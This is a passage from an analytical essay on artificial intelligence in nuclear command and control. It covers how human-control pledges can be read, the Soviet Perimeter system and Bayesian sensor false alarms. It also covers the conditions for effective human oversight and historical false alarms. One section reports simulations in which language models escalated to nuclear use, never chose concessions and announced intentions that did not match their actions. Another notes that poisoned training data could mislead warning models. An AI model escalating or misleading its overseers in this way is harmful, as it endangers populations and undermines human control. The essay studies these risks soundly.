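At least one official who pushed for the American commitment reads it narrowly. Chris McGuire, the other guest in the ChinaTalk interview, worked for the AI commission and then at the White House, where he proposed in mid-2021 that the government renounce AI for nuclear decision-making. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong, expects AI throughout the command system, and says that "pressing the button must stay with the president". This is consistent with the posture review, which allows AI anywhere in the system as long as a human is in the loop at each critical step. However, his explanation leaves out the step of informing the president.

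McGuire's version is narrower than the narrow reading in one respect, because it applies only to the first use. After that, he expects AI to make many decisions, "potentially even including employment decisions, but not the initial one". The posture review arguably allows this, because it covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, and a second strike in the middle of a war might be neither. The joint paper covers decisions "concerning" nuclear use, which include a second strike.

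### Eight cases

The table applies the three readings to eight arrangements, some real and some imagined.

| Case | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI launches on its own sensor data | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A Perimeter-type system opens launch authority to a surviving crew | No breach | Disputed, if missiles launch without their own crews | Breach if sensors alone establish that the conditions hold |
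| A leader adopts an automatic launch rule in advance | Disputed | Breach | Breach |
| An AI alert triggers the emergency conference | No breach | No breach | Breach if the alert is "critical" and no officer confirms it |
| Software produces a fused estimate that an attack is under way | No breach | No breach | Breach unless an officer approves the estimate |
| AI ranks the menu of strike options | No breach | No breach | Breach unless planners approve the ranking |
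| AI chooses aim points after the order | No breach | Breach unless a person approves them | Breach unless a person approves them |
| Conventional forces use AI to track an opponent's mobile missiles | No breach | No breach | Breach only if unchecked tracks feed a nuclear decision |

An AI that launches on its own sensor data is the only case that clearly violates the pledge under all three readings. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) surveyed public sources from the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT and inferred that all of them reject complete automation of nuclear decisions. Complete automation is also the easiest option for states to give up. McGuire recalls that when he first suggested the commitment, Pentagon officials found it odd and asked, "Why would anyone do that?"

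The alert that triggers the conference is harder to classify. If software assigned the confidence rating that brings the president to the phone, a government could argue that this step was not critical, because a conference commits nobody to anything. But the president's time to decide starts running with the conference, and everything he hears afterwards is about an attack that may not exist. Under the stricter test of "critical", letting software assign that rating is a breach of the pledge.

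In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) thinks it possible that the Russian system automatically sends its most serious alarm, "a massive launch", to the General Staff, and that lower command centres evaluate it afterwards. This would not require AI. Shanahan points out that the 2022 joint paper doesn't mention AI, so its promise of human control applies to old electronics as much as to new software. Russia never made that promise, but a Western government with the same arrangement would need to explain how it kept humans in control.

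The word "critical" does not exclude the fused estimate, because it is hard to see what would be critical to informing the president if the conclusion that an attack is under way is not. The narrow and middle readings do not cover the estimate, since a president who acts on a wholly machine-made one still gives the order himself and his officers still carry it out.

A government has a better defence when software gives the president a ranked menu of options, because he sees several, can choose the lowest-ranked one, and so is himself the human in the loop. This defence works for the ranking but less well for what the software left off the list. Vaddi imagines AI recommending options and advising that some targets no longer matter or that other weapons have already destroyed them. A president can't approve the removal of a target he never saw, so on the wide reading planners would have to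 approve the menu before it reached him.

The aim points chosen after the order can determine how many people die. In its handbook on nuclear matters, the U.S. Department of Defense describes how planners compare a weapon's yield and accuracy with a target's size, vulnerability and defences, while also considering collateral damage. Vaddi describes a possible future in which a president gives "overall blanket approval" by approving "option 1A" against China's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find the targets themselves. He says the United States has no nuclear delivery system that works this way. The narrow reading would let it build one, because a human authorised the strike, but the middle reading wouldn't unless a person approved each aim point or at least the final list. A lawyer might reply that a crew member turning a key is one of the "positive human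 actions" Congress asked for, and that Congress didn't say how many were needed.

Using AI to track mobile missiles falls almost completely outside the pledges, yet Shanahan considers it especially destabilising. If AI can follow mobile launchers or submarines continuously, a state that relies on them to survive a first strike may lose confidence in them, and both sides then have more reason to strike first. The pledges could cover this tracking only under the wide reading, and only if the tracks fed into a nuclear decision. Each pledge applies to a state's own decision to use nuclear weapons, not to actions that might frighten its opponent into using them. According to Saltini, China separately holds that nuclear-weapon states should not use AI-enabled systems to strike one another's strategic assets, including nuclear forces.

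### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter for a war in which its leaders were dead or cut off. Podvig, who writes for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, describes how it fits into the wider launch procedure. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After a validated alarm, the political and military leaders would confer and could send a "preliminary command", which activated the channels for a launch order but did not itself order a launch. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leadership decided whether to fire.

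According to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), three people in Russia carry the "nuclear briefcase" terminals: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. At least two of them must provide a code to permit the use of nuclear weapons.

The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to issue the launch order itself, provided the post could establish that nuclear weapons had exploded and that the leadership and its central command post were gone. Perimeter was one way of delivering such an order. It used missiles carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads to send the launch command directly to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

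The main dispute is whether anybody had to be alive in the reserve post. In the famous Dead Hand version, the post issues the order automatically once the conditions are met. Podvig says this version was never built. His best evidence is an internal document from 1985, which he published in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2006). In the document, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid proper attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would switch on in a crisis and tell the adversary about.

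An official's complaint that his colleagues have ignored an idea is strong evidence that they hadn't yet built it. The document can't show what anyone built later, and Podvig accepts that today's procedures may differ from the Soviet ones. He also says it is unknown how much autonomy the reserve post's operators had.

The evidence on the other side is thinner. Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher who served in the Soviet air force, calls Perimeter an "automated complex" and repeats an unconfirmed claim that its central component runs on artificial intelligence software. But he also writes that its capabilities are unknown and that most accounts derive from rumours in the Western media. His firmest fact is that General Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. McGuire says, without explaining how he knows, that only one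 country has an automated decision system, and he attributes it to Russian leaders' distrust of their own people.

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "automated". A reader commenting on the 2006 post quoted Blair's statement that command rockets could launch nearly the whole Russian missile force "without human intervention". Podvig replied that, as he understood it, missiles could launch without the crews of their own divisions or regiments, but that this had little or nothing to do with an automatic response. So the system may work without people at the silos but still need someone in the bunker.

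If Podvig is right, Perimeter doesn't breach the pledge under the narrow reading, because a person gives the order. Under the middle reading, it depends on whether one human act in a bunker is enough when the missile crews do nothing. Under the wide reading, it depends on how the people in the bunker know that the capital has been destroyed. If they can only look at an indicator, a machine has performed the step critical to informing the decision. If Podvig is wrong and the system can act with nobody in the bunker, Perimeter is an example of the automatic launch rule.

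### Can a leader decide in advance?

A leader might order, in calm times, that missiles launch automatically if nuclear weapons explode on the country's soil and contact with the capital is lost. There is a decent case for calling this a human decision, because the leader chose the conditions, had weeks rather than minutes to consider them, and could cancel the order on any day before it took effect. A British prime minister also decides in advance when writing a letter of last resort. In 2009 Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, praised Perimeter on related grounds, though his reason could equally be used to criticize it. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told a journalist, in an article that appears on History News Network as *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*.

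The designers of the Soviet warning satellites made a similar argument. Ryabikhin reports that they first planned a visual channel, through which an operator would judge the missile situation alongside the automatic channel, but later removed it. They reasoned that highly qualified people write the algorithm and keep testing and improving it, whereas an operator has less training and can be affected by emotion. If that is true of warning, it might also be true of launching.

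However, someone or something still has to judge whether the rule's conditions have been met. A submarine captain with a letter of last resort makes that judgment himself and can hesitate or refuse, whereas under an automatic rule a machine makes it, at the moment when a mistake would matter most. The leader who sets an automatic rule must also foresee every exception. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, on the assumption that it was an accident. They could have decided this at the time, but a machine could hold back only if someone had thought of the exception beforehand.

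The argument for advance decisions is also too broad. If adopting a rule is enough, then an AI that launches on its own sensor data also has a human decision behind it, because somebody switched it on. The narrow reading would then forbid only malfunctions, meaning launches that no person had ever permitted, which governments already oppose without a pledge.

An automatic launch could arguably count as a leader's decision if the leader set the rule that triggers it. A leader who specifies two observable conditions knows roughly what he has ordered. He doesn't know this if he leaves the judgment to a trained model that infers an attack from thousands of signals, because nobody can list the conditions under which it will fire. The argument is reasonable, but it supports older rule-based systems more than AI. The better AI becomes at weighing evidence that no rule could specify, the less its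 launches can count as the leader's decisions.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) separates two ideas that the defence treats as one. Some people insist on human control over a system, partly in order to assign responsibility, while others want only to preserve human intent. A launch rule preserves the leader's intent as it stood on the day he adopted it, and he is responsible for the rule, but he doesn't control what happens on the day of the launch. While he is alive and can cancel the rule, he is on the loop, since the missiles will go if he does nothing, but after he dies nobody is on the loop.

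Adopting an automatic launch rule is a human decision, but using the weapons under it is not. Not all the pledges make this distinction. China's white paper says humans should take "the ultimate responsibility" and "unauthorized actions" should be prevented, and a launch that the leader authorised years earlier could meet both conditions. The Biden–Xi sentence requires human control over the decision, and a government could claim to have exercised that control in advance. Only wording about execution rules out such a launch, because an automatic rule leaves no "positive human action" between the president's decision and the launch.

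### Why governments might want the ambiguity

Governments can agree on a statement much more easily if they don't have to define its terms. Vaddi says the United States worked for a couple of years to get a statement from China, and the result was "much simpler" and "less expansive" than the American policy. He wouldn't call it an agreement, but in his experience getting the same sentence into both governments' read-outs counts as a win. If the United States had insisted on the word "informing", it might well have got no statement at all.

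Vagueness also protects secrets, because to define its critical actions, a state would have to describe how a warning reaches its leader, which would help anyone planning to hack or bomb the route. Saltini found that most published literature concerns the United States, that information about AI in France's nuclear systems is scarce, and that Russia is even less transparent than China about what human control involves.

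Governments may also want to keep their options open. McGuire says he and his colleagues found no clear line to draw other than the president's decision, and he thinks the Pentagon is reasonably uncomfortable about "drawing red lines anywhere else". Governments may also want to preserve a threat. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites recent experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. Belyakov seems to have understood this in 1985, when he wanted to notify the adversary. A state would give up that threat by plainly renouncing automatic launch rules, but could revive it in a crisis if it had left the matter vague. Podvig makes a comparable point about Russian doctrine, which now mentions launching on reliable warning of an attack. He writes that the statement may be there to make an attacker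 uncertain and doesn't prove that Russia prefers to launch that way.

Some of the ambiguity may come from busy officials who didn't think the subject mattered much, rather than from calculation. McGuire says the American sentence slipped into the 2022 posture review almost because Pentagon officials had "bigger fish to fry".

Russia's behaviour looks more deliberate. Besides "meaningful human control", it objected to putting "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define the phrase, according to the Arms Control Association. Yet its own 2026 national report, which it can interpret for itself, relies on "human involvement". Russia apparently objects to an undefined term only where others could hold it to that term.

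The drawback is that two states can keep the same pledge while doing very different things. Suppose one lets software rate the warning, write the estimate and rank the options, and asks its leader only for a yes or a no, while the other has officers approve every step. Both can truthfully say that humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so neither could accuse the other of breaking its pledge. In a crisis, each may expect the other to work as it does. The slower state may count on its rival's officers to catch a false alarm when no officers there review the warning. The faster state may read its rival's silence as preparation when officers there are still checking.

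Defenders of vague pledges can say that the alternative was silence, which is probably true of the Biden–Xi sentence. Secrecy is a weaker excuse, because a government could say whether an automatic launch rule counts as a human decision, or whether its pledge covers the choice of aim points, without describing any sensors or communication links. A government that doesn't address those points either wants to keep its options open or hasn't decided on its position. The second explanation is more likely than it sounds, since Saltini found that governments and experts in the five states had barely debated what AI in auxiliary systems would mean for nuclear command.

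## How AI can shape the decision before a leader makes it

A leader with sole authority over nuclear weapons can judge only the information that officers and machines provide. AI can affect which signals the warning system flags, how certain an attack looks, which options the briefing includes, and how many minutes remain to decide. Each of these effects could make a mistaken launch more or less likely.

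### What the warning system flags

Nearly everything that early-warning sensors pick up is harmless. A program can score each signal for how closely it resembles a missile launch and pass on only those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faint or unusual launches but also lets through more false alarms. A program that is better at telling launches from lookalikes can reduce both missed launches and false alarms.

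Shanahan is wary of AI in most nuclear roles but thinks it could improve stability through better early warning and steadier tracking. Some Chinese scholars agree. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites an academic at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgment less likely.

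The harm is harder to notice because warning officers can question an alarm, but not a signal that the program has already discarded as noise. The program may also be least reliable in a real attack. Engineers have no real attacks to learn from, so they have to train and test it on missile tests and simulations. A real attacker might use new missiles, unusual flight paths or decoys designed to exploit the program's weaknesses, and then its test scores would be a poor guide to its performance.

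Testing the program by itself isn't enough either, since other programs will use its output. Shanahan warns that errors could spread from one connected system to the next, and that no existing simulation reproduces how the whole American command system would work in a real crisis.

### Why warning systems use two kinds of sensor

Even a very accurate sensor gives weak evidence of a very rare event. The following calculation is illustrative and uses round, invented numbers.

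Suppose a sensor checks for an attack once an hour, and the chance that one is under way at any check is one in a million, or about one attack every 114 years. The sensor raises an alert 99% of the time when there is an attack, and once in 10,000 checks when there isn't, which is about one false alert every fourteen months.

In a billion checks there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would catch 990 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms. So only 990 of roughly 101,000 alerts would be real, which is about 1%. The general formula is Bayes' rule, where p is the chance of an attack before the alert (the "prior"), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate:

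chance of an attack after one alert = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If a second sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, both would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, but both would raise a false alarm at the same time only about ten times. When both raise an alert, the chance of a real attack is therefore about 99%.

That figure depends on the sensors failing separately. If a single AI model interprets both and makes the same mistake about both, the second alert adds nothing and the chance stays near 1%. Even a small overlap in their errors does a lot of damage:

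| What the sensors report | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| One alert | About 1% |
| Two alerts, with independent errors | About 99% |
| Two alerts, if 1 in 100 false alarms affects both sensors | About 49% |
| Two alerts, if 1 in 10 false alarms affects both sensors | About 9% |
| Two alerts, if every error affects both sensors | About 1% |

In the last four rows, an officer could truthfully tell the president that two sensors have reported an attack, and the president would have no way of knowing which row described his situation.

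The American rule of dual phenomenology, which keeps satellites and radars independent, guards against this problem. Sunlight reflecting off clouds might set off a satellite's infrared sensor, but it won't produce a radar track, and a fault in a radar's electronics won't produce heat. A second sensor can also cancel an alarm. In this example, if the satellites raise an alert but a radar that should detect the missiles does not, the chance of a real attack falls from 1% to about 0.01%.

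AI can remove this independence even if the hardware stays separate, most obviously if one model processes both streams of data. Two separate models could also share blind spots if engineers trained them on the same simulated attacks, and an enemy who corrupted that training data could mislead both. Sensor management could remove it more subtly. Hays expects AI to decide which sensor should track what, and if a satellite alert raises the radar software's estimate of the probability that a missile is in one patch of sky, the software may accept a weaker echo there as confirmation.

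A single model with the raw data from both sensors would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million to match two ordinary independent sensors. It might make far fewer mistakes than the older programs, but even cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise the chance that an alarm signals a real attack from 1% to only 9%. Testing for the required rate would also be difficult. At one check an hour, testers would wait about 11,000 years on average to see one false alarm. They could run simulated checks much faster, but they would then have to trust the simulation.

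### How certain an attack looks

The prior probability of an attack in that calculation comes mainly from intelligence. Analysts ask whether a rival has dispersed its bombers, sent submarines to sea or threatened war. If their findings raised that probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, a single alert from the same sensor would mean a 91% chance of a real attack instead of 1%. Combining intelligence from different sources can therefore matter as much as the sensors.

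AI could help by processing far more reports in a few minutes than a staff could, and by flagging when an apparent attack contradicts other evidence. The rival's leaders might be travelling in public, for example, while its other forces are at rest. In a 2018 report that Saalman summarises, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when nuclear powers distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions.

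Shanahan's main worry is that AI will create "false confidence" in the information that leaders receive. This could happen in mundane ways. Suppose an intelligence service intercepts one ambiguous message, three agencies circulate reports about it and a newspaper covers it. A language model summarising all four documents might present them as four sources. If the same message also influenced the software that interprets radar data, officers would count it again when they combined the two estimates. An enemy could also plant evidence. Shanahan mentions faked recordings of political and military leaders, and machine-written disinformation designed to distort warning indicators.

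Human staffs also count evidence twice and fall for forgeries, and Shanahan accepts that some effects of AI may differ little from what came before. But several people are less likely to make the same mistake at once than several copies of the same software. American warning data go to teams at several headquarters, so if one team misreads them, another may object. If all the teams use the same software, they may agree for the same wrong reason, and the president will probably take their agreement as confirmation.

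### Which options reach the leader

Doubts about the warning can disappear before anyone drafts a response. A program that writes strike options needs a description of the attack as input. If that input is only "an attack is under way", the program will look for the best responses as if the attack were certain, even if the warning teams think the chance is only 49%. It might then rank waiting ten minutes for more evidence last, or omit it.

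Software also needs a measure for ranking the options. Immediate launch comes first if the measure is how many of the country's own silo-based missiles escape destruction, while waiting comes first if it is the risk of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Planners or engineers would have chosen the measure long before the crisis, and the president would see only the resulting ranking. SIPRI (2025) warns that opaque recommendations from decision-support systems can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

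The same tools could help a leader hold back by working out a more limited strike than the prepared plans contain, updating the estimates of civilian deaths, or showing how many submarines would survive if he waited. Kimball describes a bleaker version, in which a leader with little time receives a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms. Which version occurs depends less on how good the AI is than on what the armed forces ask it to do. A military intent on launching its silo-based missiles may never ask it to analyze the benefits of waiting.

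### Language models in simulated crises

A language model could draft such a menu, and experiments give some idea of which options it might favour. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each pair met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once.

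The two invented states loosely resembled the superpowers around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and better missiles, and the other had a much larger army. On each turn, both models chose simultaneously from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They also announced their intentions, which didn't have to match what they did.

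Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. Each option's description corresponded to a value on a scale that ran up to 1,000, and he defined tactical use as anything at 450 or above. The option at 450 is a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, but two of the options above it are threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a final warning before a strategic strike. The 95% may include games in which a model made a threat but fired nothing. Payne mentions only three cases of a model making such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so most of the games must still have involved actual use.

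Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by giving any nuclear-level choice a 5–15% chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder. In one of them, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes that it described as "controlled" and "strictly limited" to military targets, and the rule turned them into an attack on cities. A leader who read that description on a menu of options would learn very little about the risk of choosing those strikes.

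No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing, which is the most worrying result for decision support. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring offers a simpler explanation. Whichever side took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game, so concessions rarely made sense. Even so, a language model asked for a list of options may not include backing down unless someone tells it to.

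GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Such sensitivity to deadlines would be alarming in an adviser for a half-hour crisis, but the deadline games also had more extreme stories. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories, though he thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadlines were the cause.

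The study can't show how a real command system would behave, or whether a president with machine-written options would launch more often. The models played the leaders themselves, with no sensors, no alerts that might be false, and no human who could reject their advice. No people played the same games for comparison, although Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. He also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

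Earlier models gave worse explanations for their decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, describes a simulation in which GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences, launched a full nuclear attack and gave the reason, "I just want to have peace in the world." Any officer would reject that explanation, but the models in Payne's games wrote far more coherent strategic arguments, so bad advice from them would be harder to spot.

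### Whether AI gives the leader more time

Supporters of AI in nuclear command often say it will give leaders more time, while critics say it will give them less. Both claims are plausible, partly because they concern different stages of a crisis.

Once missiles are in the air, their flight time limits how long a leader has to decide, and software can't change that. On Blair's timetable for a Russian attack, the president is briefed from minute 9 to minute 10 and has to decide by about minute 17. If AI helped assess the attack and prepare options faster, so that the briefing ran from minute 6 to minute 7, he would have about ten minutes to deliberate afterward instead of about seven.

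The president would spend all three extra minutes with evidence from only one kind of sensor, because the missiles have to rise into view and radar reports would still not arrive until minute 10. He could use the time to ask questions and study his options, but he would have no more time with radar data than before. Time saved after the decision would help him more. If transmitting and carrying out an order took two minutes less, he could wait until minute 19 to decide and would have more radar data, though the crews would have less time to notice a mistake.

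Critics worry mostly about the hours and days before any missile is launched. SIPRI warns that even non-nuclear uses of AI may leave less time for decisions and increase the risk of miscalculation. If AI helps conventional forces find and hit targets faster, a government could lose in an afternoon what it would once have lost in a week, and it would have less time to negotiate before considering nuclear weapons. Kimball thinks the faster pace could also weaken human oversight of the plans, long before anyone has to choose between them.

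Armed forces may also use the time AI saves them to act sooner. According to Kimball, the commander of US nuclear forces said in October 2024 that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage". If both sides adopt faster software, neither gains an advantage over the other, but each may expect the other to move earlier and feel it has to do the same. Staff within a headquarters could also fill the saved time with more updates and another round of options.

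AI would probably give a leader a few more minutes after a missile launch, but it could easily take away more time than that before one. There are no published measurements of either effect. Exercise records could show whether commanders use faster software to brief the president earlier or to demand his answer sooner, but governments keep those records secret.

### Finding hidden missiles

AI used outside the nuclear command system can also shorten the time an opponent has to decide. If it makes mobile launchers and submarines easier to find, the state that owns them has more reason to strike first, as Shanahan warns.

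Chen and Zhu made this argument from China's side. They wrote that AI can cause trouble by weakening the credibility of a country's retaliation, even if it doesn't destroy the country's ability to retaliate. They said American technology for tracking mobile launchers had already increased Chinese and Russian concern. In their account, leaders who doubt their own retaliatory forces come under pressure to strike first or to build more dangerous weapons to compensate. An arms race might then push countries into fielding unsafe AI systems. Eventually a government could have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

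Chen and Zhu didn't think this was inevitable. A country could harden its missile silos, deceive the systems searching for its forces, or attack the enemy's detection devices. Attacking those devices seems the most dangerous, because an enemy that suddenly lost its sensors might think a nuclear attack was about to begin. Chen and Zhu acknowledged that such efforts could lead to accidental escalation.

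The fear could then affect the other side's warning system. Suppose neither of two rival states has given a machine any control over its nuclear weapons, but one uses AI to track the other's launchers. The other responds by scattering its launchers and raising their alert level. The first state's software detects the unusual movement and reports that an attack has become more likely. An alert that officers would have dismissed the week before now looks convincing.

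AI tracking of mobile missiles and submarines could influence a government's decision to adopt launch on warning even if the tracking doesn't work, because the government will act on what it fears an opponent can do. Nobody has shown publicly that AI can follow either continuously, and a country that hides them has every reason to improve its decoys. Shanahan similarly thinks the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command, or considering less human oversight, could be destabilising.

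### What is in use now

There is little public evidence about how AI is actually used. In a March 2026 statement quoted by Kimball, the commander of US Strategic Command said AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and connected this to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce. That sounds at least as much like staff using general analytical tools as like new software in the warning network.

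In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, said that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continued, such as using AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattacks. They said the department was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

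A president facing a nuclear decision would rely on much of the same intelligence staff as for other decisions, so AI could shape his briefing even if no nuclear programme had adopted it. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, so even insiders might struggle to trace AI's influence.

According to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*, AI and machine learning clearly now contribute to many nuclear command systems. The chapter assumes they are used mainly for support work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and routinely monitoring nuclear forces, rather than for launch authority, targeting or crisis decision support. It relies on an assumption because every nuclear-armed state keeps its command system secret.

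Saalman's more specific survey lists areas where AI "may have been" or is being integrated in the United States, including diagnostics for the nuclear command network, maintenance and planning for B-52 bombers, and management of the nuclear stockpile. For China, she lists precision guidance for the DF-26 missile, and decision-making and situational awareness in radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. India's official sources say little about nuclear uses, but she finds indications that AI is used to manufacture nuclear-capable missiles.

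The evidence can't establish that China has gone further in using AI for early warning, or that the United States has put more AI into maintenance, although published sources give that impression. Saalman had to combine official documents with technical, media and industry reports, and she found far more official material on the United States than on China. American officials can publish details about bomber maintenance while withholding details about warning software, and a Chinese manufacturer may call a radar intelligent in order to sell it. "Decision-making" in a radar could mean anything from filtering out birds to judging whether an attack has begun.

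## When a human in the loop has real control

A chain of software could process satellite and radar data without human involvement, then present a confident recommendation to a national leader, who answers yes or no. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that this leader would technically be "in the loop" and that the arrangement would also count as "political control", the phrase in Britain's pledge. He finds this "hardly reassuring" because the leader would know nothing about the supposed attack except what the software reported.

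The leader in this example has formal control, which means the system can't act until a human does. Anyone with access to the procedures could confirm that. Effective control is harder to establish, because it depends on what the person knows and can do at the time.

### Four conditions

A person has effective control over a decision to the extent that he meets four conditions:

- Some of his information comes from outside the system. A second report from the same software doesn't count, and neither does an officer reading the software's output aloud.
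- He has time to use that information, which means time to ask a question and hear the answer before the choice expires.
- He is competent to question the system, or can reach an adviser who is. One of them has to know how it tends to fail.
- He is free to refuse. The system must not go ahead without him, and the people around him must treat "no" as a real answer.

A president can meet these conditions and still agree with the machine. If he checks a warning, finds it sound and acts on it, he is in control. The conditions also depend on one another, since extra minutes help little if he has no new information to examine.

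Even without AI, an American president deciding whether to launch under attack meets these conditions poorly. He has only a few minutes, depends on the warning system and faces the pressure to say yes that Blair described. He would have much fuller control if he were deciding, several days into a conventional war, whether to use a nuclear weapon first. So AI would enter a system in which effective control is already weak in one kind of crisis and fairly strong in others.

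Different people in the chain also need control over different things. A missile crew is supposed to check that an order is authentic, not judge whether the war is wise. The officer who rates the warning needs all four conditions as much as the president does, because the president will act on that rating.

### "Meaningful human control"

Diplomats faced the same problem in UN talks on autonomous weapons, where some adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". Lin concedes that neither "meaningful" nor "appropriate" has a firm definition but thinks both help because they make people ask what the human is there to do.

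Russia objects to the term "meaningful human control" for more than its lack of a clear legal definition. In its reply to the General Assembly on military AI, Russia wrote that such terms have "no general relation to law" and only politicise the discussion, and it made the same objection in a submission on autonomous weapons. In a June 2026 working paper, it added that reliability, explainability and traceability are "subjective, non-legal in nature" (Russian Federation, 2026). All three documents concern military AI in general rather than nuclear weapons.

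Russia has a point, because states could interpret "meaningful" to suit themselves, just as they can with "critical" in the 2022 joint paper. But the law of war, which Russia accepts, already relies on words like this. It forbids attacks expected to cause "excessive" civilian harm, and no treaty gives a number for that. Russia's own texts are no more precise. In its reply to the General Assembly, Russia says that an official who orders the use of an AI weapon should have "adequate knowledge and skills", which is close to the competence condition above. The 2026 paper lists "increasing reliability" as a way of maintaining human control, although it dismisses reliability as subjective two pages earlier.

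The main disagreement is about when humans exercise control. Russia says control need not be direct and can include testing, limits on targets and areas, the ability to switch a system off, and supervision of the factory. A state that skipped these precautions would have little control. But on this view, engineers who tested a warning program years ago have already exercised human control over it, even if nobody can question its output during a crisis. Russia also treats the choice of methods as an internal sovereign matter, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*.

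The four conditions avoid part of Russia's objection because they depend on facts, such as how many minutes the leader has to decide and whether any of his evidence comes from elsewhere. Governments would still have to agree on how many minutes are enough.

### The critics' argument

Critics of the human-control pledges argue roughly as follows:

1. The leader sees only what the system passes on.
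2. People under time pressure tend to accept a machine's advice.
3. So a human can authorise a launch without controlling it.

Lin makes the first two points. Paul Scharre put the conclusion more bluntly in January 2025 at the *PONI Live Debate*, held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Even with a human in the loop, he said, "we would be ceding judgment to AI".

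The conclusion is only that this can happen, so the premises don't have to hold in every crisis. The first premise also matters more to the argument than the second. Suppose a leader is stubborn and distrusts computers, but has no information except the computer's. He can refuse to launch, but he can't tell when he should, so his refusal is a guess. A deferential leader in his place would launch on a false alarm, while the stubborn one might ignore a real attack. Neither has real control over the outcome, because neither can tell whether an attack is real.

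### Three false alarms

The first premise is easiest to test against cases in which a warning system was wrong and somebody noticed.

On 5 October 1960, a new American missile-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large attack. Its beam had bounced off the moon, which was rising over Norway, and the designers had not prepared the computers for echoes from so far away. At NORAD's headquarters in Colorado, the Canadian deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. He was in New York for the UN General Assembly, and Moscow was unlikely to start a nuclear war while he was there.

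On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet strike. Somebody had loaded a training tape into an operational computer, an error Lin calls inexplicable. Officers checked with the warning sites, whose satellites and radars had detected nothing, and judged the alarm false within minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard.

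Lin argues that an AI given the job of combining all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have treated the tape as a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains everything the sensors would report in one. He says only someone who could look beyond the data would have recognised the mistake. That is true of software that reads from the computer holding the tape, but the officers resolved the alarm by checking the sensors directly, which the tape had not affected. Software with its own connection to the sensors could have made the same check, probably faster. The 1979 alarm is therefore a better argument for independent access to the sensor data than for a human who sees only the computer's output.

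On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported one missile coming from the United States, then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. According to Scharre, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker outside Moscow, doubted the alarm because an American surprise attack would have used far more than five missiles, and because he knew that the satellite system was new and might well be faulty. Soviet ground radars also did not confirm the attack.

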